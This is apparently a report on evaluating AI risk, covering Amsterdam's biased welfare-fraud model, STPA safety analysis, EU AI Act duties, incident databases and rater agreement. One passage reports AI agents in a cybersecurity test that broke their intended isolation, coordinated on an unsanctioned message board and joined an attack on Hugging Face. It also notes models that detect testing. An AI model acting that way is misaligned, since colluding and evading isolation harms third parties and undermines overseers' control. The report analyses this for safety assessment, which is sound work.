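| False positive rate | Of those with nothing to investigate, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, what share has nothing to investigate? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

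The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on the first three measures, but disadvantaged Dutch people on the last, because more of the flags against them were wrong. The city could not equalise all the measures, because when the share of applications that deserve investigation differs between groups, closing the gap on one measure widens it on another. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

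In 2022 the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do before they automate a decision, and found that their mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals more.

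The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. They did the opposite among applicants who had not deserved it. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

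The live pilot began in the spring or summer of 2023 (the sources give different months) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking the right ones.

### Why the test results did not carry over

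The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Those people were already under suspicion, so more than half of them had deserved investigation. In the city's ordinary screening, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Such a difference can ruin a good test result even if the model itself works exactly as before. Suppose it flags 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't:

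| Per 1,000 applications | If 50% deserve investigation | If 7% do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 350 | 49 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 30% | 85% |

Lighthouse thinks that a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain. One suspect is the fairness measure, because it also depends on who applies:

False positive share = false positive rate × share of the group with nothing to investigate

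The figures for the first model imply that about 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch people in that data had nothing to investigate. If reweighting led the model to wrongly flag 14% of everyone in each group, its false positive rates among people with nothing to investigate would be about 35% for non-Dutch people and 26% for Dutch people. If those rates held for live applicants, and 93% of both groups had nothing to investigate, the model would wrongly flag 32% of all non-Dutch applicants and 25% of all Dutch applicants. A model that was fair in the test would then be unfair in use without having changed. This shift would have hurt non-Dutch applicants, but Dutch applicants fared worse in the pilot, so some other factor that nobody has identified must have outweighed it.

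Chance may have contributed to the gap. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap means it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A fair model could easily produce that difference. At a 30% rate, the gap would be 240 men and 293 women, which is hard to attribute to chance. At the 10% rate, the city would need about 6,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, or roughly a year at the pilot's pace. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, asked for about another 12 months of testing.

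De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and the team was uncomfortable continuing when real people might suffer the consequences. In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

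The bias tests also missed groups that nobody had thought to include. Lighthouse found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that reweighting by nationality had made this worse. The city confirmed that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

A bias measurement therefore applies only to a particular model, threshold and group of people. A hospital buying a CV tool that scored well on bias at another hospital would need to know at least what share of applicants there were qualified and whether its own applicants are similar. It should still count the tool's errors again after the first few hundred decisions. An old result can easily stay on record after the setting it came from has changed. For example, the Amsterdam register entry marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists equal treatment and better accuracy among its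 advantages.

### Tracing harm through a whole system

A bias test examines what a model produces, but other harms arise from how people, software and rules interact, even when each works as intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding these harms, treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a broken part. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for complex systems such as aircraft, and Touzet and colleagues include it among the older safety techniques that assessors could adapt to advanced AI.

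A hypothetical AI tool in a hospital's emergency department reads each patient's symptoms and vital signs on arrival and suggests a priority from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). A nurse accepts the suggestion or changes it.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, in this case a patient dying or suffering lasting damage while waiting. They then describe the hazard that leads to those losses, which is a seriously ill patient waiting longer than is safe.

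Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back.

| Controller | Controls | By means of | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The tool | Updates and instructions | Error reports from the hospital |
| Manager | The nurses | Staffing and targets | Average waiting times; how often nurses change a suggestion |
| Nurse | The queue | Setting and raising priorities | The tool's suggestion; a glance at the waiting room |

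In the third step they take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA has four standard ways for this to happen. For the nurse's decision to raise a patient's priority, they might be:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action when it is needed | A patient gets worse in the waiting room and stays at priority 4 |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | The nurse moves a worried but stable patient ahead of someone with internal bleeding |
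| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse raises the priority two hours after the patient's blood pressure fell |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The nurse moves a patient up for a scan, then returns them to the queue before anyone reads the result |

Finally, the analysts look for causal scenarios that explain why a sensible person or a working machine would do each of these things. For example, the tool correctly rated the patient priority 4 on arrival, but nobody gives it new measurements when she gets worse. The provider assumed that nurses would recheck patients, while the nurses assume that the tool would warn them. The manager also regards changing the tool's suggestions as wasted time, so on a busy night the nurses change fewer of them.

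The patient in this scenario could die without any component failing, so a list of failures such as a faulty sensor, a software crash and perhaps a careless nurse would miss this danger. The tool might have scored very well on an accuracy test, since the test would compare its ratings with the patient's condition on arrival. STPA also points to remedies outside the model, such as making one nurse responsible for rechecks, showing how old each patient's measurements are, and no longer treating changed suggestions as a fault.

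STPA doesn't estimate how often the scenario will happen, so a regulator can't compare the result with a numerical limit or use it to rank two hospitals. A real analysis can also identify hundreds of unsafe actions, and someone has to decide which ones matter. STPA is better for deciding what to measure. Once the hospital knows about this scenario, it can count how many patients wait more than an hour without a recheck, which it might not have thought to do otherwise.

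### When the agents find a connection nobody drew

Analysts can only include connections they know about in the diagram. In July 2026, OpenAI meant to isolate AI agents from one another during a cybersecurity test, but the agents found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this cooperation.

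Testing a larger group would help, but Touzet and colleagues doubt that laboratory results can show with certainty how AI systems will behave in other environments or with one another. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how they will behave in use.

### Watching the system after release

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, this includes the system's interaction with other AI systems. The provider writes a monitoring plan in advance as part of the technical documentation. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. The main duties for providers of hiring tools begin three months after that deadline.

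The plan matters because monitoring detects only the problems it is set up to measure. In the Amsterdam pilot, the city found the bias by comparing wrong flags between groups, and no single application would have revealed it. Such comparisons are harder for the provider of a CV tool, because employers hold most of the data and may not know which rejected applicants were qualified.

Article 73 covers serious incidents. These include death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. There are also final deadlines, which run from the day it becomes aware of the incident:

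| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities. Providers of some systems have narrower reporting duties because other laws already require reports. If the triage tool is a medical device, for example, the provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, and a patient's death would be reported under medical-device law. An authority that reads only its AI Act reports would therefore miss the most serious failures.

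It isn't clear when these duties take practical effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists 2 August 2026 as the date both articles start to apply to AI in regulated products. But the rules that determine which of those products count as high-risk don't apply until August 2028, so it is hard to see whom the articles bind before then. Guidance on incident reporting is also late. The European Commission published a draft in September 2025, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

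Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents separately, to the AI Office under Article 55. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that similar incidents in future may not be. An assessor may learn as much from a near miss as from a successful attack, but a reporting duty that depends on serious harm will often exclude near misses.

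### What incident databases can and cannot show

Researchers also collect incidents in public databases, such as the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. An incident gets into one of these only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public. Those chances differ enormously between harms. Suppose that in one year chatbots give 100 people dangerous medical advice and half of the cases reach the news, while CV tools wrongly reject 10,000 people and one case in 1,000 becomes known:

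| | Actual cases | Cases in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | 100 | 50 |
| Wrongful rejections | 10,000 | 10 |

The database would make the rarer harm look five times as common as the other, when it is actually a hundredth as common. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many people used the systems safely. The number of recorded cases may rise because of more harm, more users or more attention from journalists.

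This bias carries over into studies that rely on the data. Vei and colleagues used the AIAAIC Repository to rank types of harm and concluded that political and physical harms needed the most urgent attention. They may be right, but the repository is more likely to include a faked video of a politician, which is made to be seen, than an applicant's rejection, because applicants seldom learn that an algorithm was involved. The researchers checked how stable the ranking was, but those checks can't correct for incidents nobody recorded.

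Incident data are more useful for showing that a harm can happen. One well-documented case is enough to add a hazard to the list, and a provider can hardly call a failure unforeseeable if a competitor has already had it. Mandatory reports should eventually fill some of the gaps in the public record, but only for harms that providers know about.

### What should reopen an assessment?

An assessor can't redo everything each week, but can decide beforehand which events would undermine the assumptions behind the assessment. For a tool like Smart Check or the triage system, they might include these:

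| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| The tool is about to serve a new group of people | Error rates and fairness measures depend on who they are |
| The provider updates the model, or the user moves the threshold | The tests covered a different system |
| Staff start to rely on the tool more, or have less time to check it | The assessment counted on them to catch mistakes |
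| Someone connects the tool to other AI systems | New interactions are possible |
| A count crosses a limit set in advance | Something has changed, even if nobody knows what |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs, here or with a similar tool | The list of scenarios or their probabilities may be wrong |

Some of these alarms can sound quickly. A screening process that flags 7% of about 120 applications a week would produce eight or nine flags in a normal week, and more than 17 would be very unlikely by chance. A model that flagged a third of applicants would set off the alarm in its first week. A moderate gap between men and women could take a year to confirm, as in the example above, so monitoring can offer little early protection against it.

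### Acting early or waiting for evidence

If some harms appear only in use, someone must decide how much use to allow before there is evidence of them. The precautionary principle is one way to approach that decision. In its best-known version, the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not delay cost-effective protection just because the science is uncertain.

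In Amsterdam, welfare recipients and advocates argued for precaution through an advisory committee called the Participation Council. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The second objection applied regardless of how well the model did on bias tests.

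The argument for going ahead was that the alternative was also unfair. When the city stopped the pilot, it returned to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. Precaution is easiest to defend when the existing practice is safe, which was not the case here. But the council's members had long said that the existing process discriminated, which was a reason for the city to repair it with or without a model.

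Waiting for evidence makes more sense if the harm is small, shows up quickly and can be put right. The pilot came fairly close to meeting these conditions, since it was short, affected a limited number of people and ended when the results were bad. Unlike a laboratory test, though, it exposed people to the harm the city wanted to avoid, because the city could find out whether a flag was wrong only by investigating the person. In the Hugging Face attack, the evidence came from harm to another company that had not agreed to take part.

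For the gravest risks, Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition of "red lines", modelled on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit a danger instead of managing it. Lawmakers can impose such a ban without first estimating the probability of harm. But they have to describe what they are banning, and an emergent harm may be one that nobody has described yet.

A staged release is often a better compromise. Suppose a tool seriously harms one user in 500. Releasing it to a million people would harm about 2,000. A first stage of 1,000 people would harm about two, with a 14% chance of harming nobody and so giving no warning. A second stage of 10,000 would harm about 20 and almost certainly reveal the problem if someone was watching for it. Staging works for harms that affect users individually, but works badly for harms that arise only in large groups, because good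 behaviour by ten agents is poor evidence of how 1,200 will behave. A developer who adds agents should therefore assess the larger group as a new system, and limit what it can access until that assessment is complete.

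## Do different assessors reach the same result?

A staged release gives an early warning only if the people watching it recognise harms. Two careful assessors can read the same chatbot reply, or the same description of a hiring tool, and disagree about whether it is dangerous. If that happens often, a system's rating depends partly on who rates it, and a company that can choose its assessor can influence its rating.

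### Agreement by luck

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two people give the same answer. It looks better than it should when most cases have the same answer. Suppose two raters each sort 100 AI systems:

| | Rater B: high-risk | Rater B: not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: high-risk** | 10 | 10 |
| **Rater A: not high-risk** | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 systems. But each of them calls 80 systems "not high-risk", so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

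Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. The low figure here reflects disagreement about which systems are high-risk. Both raters called 10 of the systems high-risk, but they disagreed about another 20. The providers of those 20 could avoid the label by hiring the rater who didn't apply it.

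Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each rater had called half the systems high-risk, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6, so kappas from different sets of systems are hard to compare.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle ordered scales, where a 4 and a 5 count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things rated. Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial", distrust data with an alpha below 0.67, and call an ICC below 0.40 poor. These cut-offs are conventions, and none of them accounts for the consequences of a wrong rating.

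### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Experts with similar training can agree very little. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies by language models to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. They used a written description of the scores and had first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

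The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the factor. Two of the factors were the severity and likelihood of harm, which together make up risk in the AI Act. Their ICCs were 0.19 and 0.16, so less than a fifth of the variation in these scores came from differences between the replies. The psychiatrists hardly distinguished severity from likelihood, as the two scores had a correlation of 0.91. A risk matrix based on their scores would therefore have shown little more than a single overall rating.

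They disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other topics. Scores typically differed from the average by 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the worst categories, though replies that might reinforce hallucinations produced as much disagreement as those about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the disagreement on every topic.

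Jafari and colleagues then interviewed the psychiatrists to find out why they differed. One put safety first and accepted replies that avoided active harm. Another asked whether the reply would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. The third stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't observe these, this psychiatrist wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries and disclaimers, including 163 of the 170 that the safety-first psychiatrist had given a 4.

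That pattern looks much more like a difference in standards than carelessness. The evidence that the harm scores reflect a coherent philosophy is weaker, because the paper describes 5 as the best score in one passage and as the greatest harm in another. The third psychiatrist's averages of 4.7 for severity and 4.8 for likelihood could therefore mean that nearly every reply was dangerous or that hardly any was. Nobody rated a reply twice, so the study can't show how consistently each psychiatrist would have rated the same reply. With three raters, all trained in the US, it shows that such disagreement can happen but not how common it is.

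### Classification under the AI Act

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted 87 requirements from Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act into three groups. Their overall kappa was 0.69.

| Type of requirement | Example | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a document | Put the provider's contact details in the instructions | 0.73 |
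| Run a process | Set up a risk management system | 0.66 |
| Deal with a risk specific to AI | Use sufficiently representative training data | 0.61 |

These raters had several advantages. They had practised on 21 of the requirements, comparing answers and revising the instructions until kappa reached at least 0.61 for every group. Those 21 requirements stayed in the final set. The raters also had similar jobs at the same institution. Even so, one pair's kappa was only 0.46 on the AI-specific risks. Sorting requirements is also probably easier than deciding how risky a particular system is.

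In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), five AI ethics experts classified two systems under the Act. All five classified a CV-ranking tool as high-risk. They disagreed about a system that predicts body statistics from medical scans, which three called high-risk, one called prohibited and one could not classify. The researchers had picked this system because the fact that decides its category is open to dispute, and two of the experts commented that the documentation did not settle it.

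The same experts rated 37 requirements that a program had tailored to the two systems. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a requirement passed 91–93% of the time, yet alpha was between −0.13 and 0.16. The mix of cases again explains the low alpha. When the experts judged whether each requirement was specific to its system, 175 of their 184 answers were "yes". They agreed on 92% of the requirements, and two people who each said "yes" at random 95% of the time would agree on about 91%.

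An alpha near zero therefore doesn't mean that the experts disagreed, because they thought so few of the requirements were weak that the set could not show whether they would agree on a bad one. A language model matched the experts' majority on the correctness of all 37 requirements, but the majority had judged every one correct, so a program that always answered "correct" would have matched it too. A sixth expert was much stricter about clarity, giving low scores to 9 of 17 requirements, while each of the other five gave a low score to at most one of those 17. The researchers left this expert's incomplete ratings out of the main figures, but including them would not have changed the majority's verdict on any requirement and would hardly have changed alpha.

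Companies will often classify their own AI systems. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), 78 employees of a large company used an online questionnaire to classify their systems under the Act. The researchers observed 11 of them and collected data from the other 67 remotely. Of the remote participants, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one about whether other EU product law requires a third-party check. In the observed sessions, people struggled with terms such as "AI system" and "safety component". Several answered the question about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse their product, when the question was about its intended use. Ten of the 11 later completed a survey, in which only half said they felt confident using the questionnaire on their own.

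This study measured difficulty and confidence, not correctness. The researchers noticed that misreadings led to wrong classifications, but they did not give an error rate. They also could not measure agreement, because the employees brought their own systems instead of classifying a common set.

Few studies have measured accuracy, and most of the available figures are for software. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a language model classified 138 possible uses of AI in phones and wearable devices. Two authors checked its answers and, after consulting a compliance expert, judged 15% of them wrong. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports scores between 0.82 and 0.88 out of 1 for automated classification of high-risk scenarios. An earlier study by Hanif and colleagues, cited by Schnitzer and colleagues, tested people without legal training, but on a draft of the Act.

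Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare with. Classifications of the phone and wearable uses were compared with the opinions of the people checking them. The benchmark used the category attached to each artificial scenario, and a scenario written to fit a category is likely to be easier to classify than a real product whose category is in doubt. Many such products have no final answer yet because no court has ruled on them.

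### When national institutes run the same test

Automated tests avoid some of these problems, but two laboratories can still get different results. In late 2024 the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed NAAIMES, published their scores:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
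|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School maths problems, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first result on the maths problems implied nearly three times as many errors as the American one, although all three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The institutes discovered only after sharing their code and logs that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final answers in different ways. Once they fixed these differences, the scores nearly matched.

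The reading test included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would make one up. The scores differed here because the American team spent more time on its instructions and let the model reason before answering, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. None of the three scores is wrong. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability would want to know what skilled testers can get a model to do, but one worried about everyday reliability would learn more from a test with ordinary instructions.

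It is hard to predict which details of a test setup will affect the result. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that included hacking tests on two models. Changing the instructions or removing one of the tools did not significantly change how often the models succeeded. Raising the temperature lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.

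*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found only three published joint exercises, the last of them from July 2025. In the second and third, the institutes mostly divided the work between them, so the results are weaker evidence of whether two institutes would reach the same result, but they do show how often AI judges disagree with people. In the second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge and human raters disagreed on up to 18.9% of replies, depending on the language. The most common reason was that a reply began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, which the judge often accepted. In the third exercise, which tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of private data, one judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks and another on 23–41%.

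The human raters were also inconsistent. Vij and colleagues report that some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In the agent tests, raters sometimes disagreed about whether there was harm. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

### Do explicit criteria help?

A natural explanation for these results is that assessors agree on what they can check in the text but not on what they have to judge. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) is a good test of this. Three language models rated 1,200 answers to patients' questions for six kinds of risky language. They scored the severity of each from 0 to 5 using anchors, which are examples of what deserves a particular score. For instance, "Stop your insulin" is a 5.

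| Kind of language | Alpha for severity |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs that should not be combined | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change a treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| High-alert drugs, such as insulin or warfarin | 0.19 |

Doshi concludes that the judges agree where the wording gives them something definite to look for, and disagree where they need clinical judgement. But the two categories with the lowest agreement also had explicit lists. One named the high-alert drugs, and the other gave hedging words, such as "might" and "possibly", that stop a claim from counting as overconfident. A judge could easily find the word "warfarin", but then had to decide whether the answer was giving an instruction or just background information. If few answers mentioned high-alert drugs in a way that counted, that rarity may also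 have lowered the category's alpha.

The choice of judge could also change a conclusion. Scores from two of the three judges showed that BioMistral, a model with extra medical training, was more overconfident than a comparable general model, while scores from the third showed no significant difference. None of the judges is a recent model, and Doshi had not yet compared their scores with those of clinicians.

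The other studies only partly support the explanation. The raters who sorted the AI Act's requirements agreed most about documents and least about AI-specific risks, although the difference was modest. The psychiatrists showed the opposite pattern, agreeing more about ADHD, where guidance is less prescriptive, than about suicide, where the safety rules are clearer. Their agreement was poor on all eight factors, even though the scores had written descriptions.

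An anchor probably helps only if assessors can apply it without making the same judgement again. If a hospital defines "high" scope as "many people affected", it replaces one vague word with another, whereas if it defines "high" as more than 500 applicants a year, two assessors with the same records will give the same grade. Similarly, the three psychiatrists would probably have agreed on whether each reply said that it came from an AI and not a professional, but they would still have disagreed about whether it needed to. With a concrete anchor, whoever writes the rubric makes the value judgement once, where others can see it and object, instead of leaving it to each assessor.

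### What training and averaging can fix

The evidence on whether training improves agreement is weak, because neither study that trained its raters compared them with untrained ones. The raters of the AI Act's requirements practised until they agreed well enough, while the psychiatrists practised for 90 minutes and still disagreed. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice would have helped, and warn that long discussions can make experts conform rather than judge independently. That is plausible given the interviews, but they did not test it, and they accept that further calibration might have removed some differences.

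Averaging does make scores more consistent. If r is the ICC for one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For severity of harm, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating (r) was 0.186. Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raises it to 0.41, the figure the study found. Averaging 14 would raise it to 0.76, which counts as excellent, and a second panel of 14 similar psychiatrists would then produce much the same averages as the first.

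But the average may not match anyone's opinion. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 for its disclaimers and another gives it 2, the average is 3, which neither would defend. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. Strict disclaimers might protect someone who relies on a chatbot too much, but drive away someone who has no other help. Averaging the scores balances these two people's interests without anyone deciding how much weight each should get. The average also depends on who is on the panel, and this panel included no patients or carers.

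Assessors can find out whether a disagreement comes from an error by comparing their evidence and reasons. The difference in maths scores nearly disappeared when the institutes read each other's code. The dispute over the medical scanning tool might disappear if the provider described the tool's intended use properly. The psychiatrists would probably still disagree about disclaimers however much more they learned about the replies, because they wanted different things from a chatbot.

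In that last case, the disagreement is useful information. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, publishing the level of agreement for each factor, and treating the most disputed replies as a reason for more caution or human review. A regulator could do more with the finding that one of three psychiatrists rejects nearly every reply because it lacks a disclaimer than with an average of 2.9.

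A company has to either release the chatbot or not, so somebody must still turn several opinions into one decision. Taking the strictest rating would be cautious, but then each additional assessor could only make the result stricter, and a system with ten assessors would look worse than an identical one with two. A regulator could instead openly choose one of the standards and have every assessor apply it. That would improve agreement but overrule experts whose view is also reasonable.

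### Agreement on the wrong answer

Assessors can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If two judges miss the same 20 out of 100 harmful replies and agree about everything else, their kappa is still 1. In the agent tests, both AI judges tended to be more lenient than people in most languages. An AI judge sometimes passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, whereas people failed it for starting the task.

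People with similar backgrounds can share the same mistakes. Schnitzer and colleagues make this point about their own four raters. The raters' agreement showed that others could apply the instructions consistently, but it didn't show that the resulting classification was correct. Adding a lawyer to the group might have improved the classification while lowering the kappa score.

To detect a shared mistake, an assessor needs something to check the ratings against. A maths test has an answer key, and a test for fraud can record whether the agent sent the money, but there is no such check for a reply to someone in distress. As one of the psychiatrists put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Assessors may learn only months later whether the person sought help or came to harm, if anyone follows up.

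A regulator could still test its assessors with cases whose outcome it knows. It could mix in systems that have already caused harm, remove identifying details, and count how many the assessors rate as risky. It would also need to include harmless systems, because otherwise an assessor who rated everything as risky would get a perfect score. Such a test can cover only harms that somebody has already noticed.

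## What must be recorded so that a conclusion can be traced to its evidence?

The three safety institutes could explain their different maths scores only because each had kept its code and logs. Similarly, a regulator who reads "the residual risk is low" two years after an assessment needs records that connect that conclusion to its evidence.

Joshua Kroll argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that records must show how a system worked and how and why its makers created it, and must connect those facts to the goals of the people who govern it. On this view, a log entry that gives an applicant 41 points isn't enough, because a reader also needs to know that the cut-off was 45, who chose it and why. Kroll compared the demands in AI principles and policy documents from around the world with the available technical tools and found gaps between them.

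*Accountability Capture*, by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, distinguishes records *from* a system, such as the 41 points, from records *about* it, such as the reasons for the cut-off. Records about a system often describe what should happen, so an auditor also needs records from it to check what does happen. For example, the instructions might tell recruiters to reread every rejected CV, but the logs might show that they open one in ten.

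### One claim, followed back

Suppose the provider of a CV-screening tool concludes that "the residual risk of wrongful rejection is low". The table uses invented details to show how that claim could be traced back through the provider's records.

| Link | What the provider recorded | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Low" means that fewer than 2% of qualified applicants lose an interview through an error. Set on 10 January, before testing | The provider may have chosen 2% after seeing the result |
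| Test result | The tool rejected 60 of 1,500 qualified applicants, or 4% (95% upper bound 4.9%) | "4%" could also mean 2 out of 50, with an upper bound of 12% |
| Dataset | CVs that two recruiters had judged qualified, each tested with a real employer's company description | Nobody can tell whether the test included an employer's context |
| System version | Version 4.2 of the tool, with its prompt, its settings and the supplier's model of 3 February | The result may belong to a different system |
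| Assumption | Recruiters reread rejected CVs and catch 70% of the errors, according to a two-week trial | The reader can't get from 4% to "low" |
| Sign-off | The head of product accepted the risk on 4 March, after seeing the upper bound | Nobody has to explain the decision |

The tool's error rate is above the threshold, so the claim of low risk depends on recruiters correcting its errors. The provider assumes they correct 70%, which leaves an error rate of 4% × 0.3 = 1.2%, or about 1.5% at the upper bound. If they corrected only 20%, the rate would be 4% × 0.8 = 3.2% and the risk would no longer be low. A reader who knows about the assumption can check the logs to see how many rejected CVs the recruiters open. Without that record, the claim may still be true, but the reader can't verify it.

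The size of the test matters almost as much. If the same 4% error rate came from 2 errors in 50, the upper bound after the recruiters' check would be about 3.6%, which would not support the claim.

Two of the links, the threshold and the sign-off, are decisions rather than measurements. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that a record of an AI system's origins must include such decisions as well as the data and settings, and finds that current tools capture only part of this. The chain can also run through several companies. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes earlier research on "decision provenance", which traces data and its effects across organisational boundaries instead of inspecting only the model. For example, an applicant might appear to have a career gap because a job board's software misread a date before the data reached the CV tool.

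### What companies have to keep

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the Act's record-keeping duties as amended this year. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the system's intended purpose, design, data sources, testing methods and risk management. Smaller companies may use a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. Under Article 17, the provider must also document who in the company is responsible for what.

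Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a CV tool must decide for itself which events are relevant. It might log every score but not whether a recruiter opened the rejected CV, in which case nobody could check the 70% figure.

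| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and quality management documents | Provider | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | At least 6 months |
| Descriptions of a general-purpose model, its evaluations and safeguards | Signatory of the Code of Practice | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
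| Records of serious incidents with such a model | Signatory of the Code of Practice | At least 5 years |

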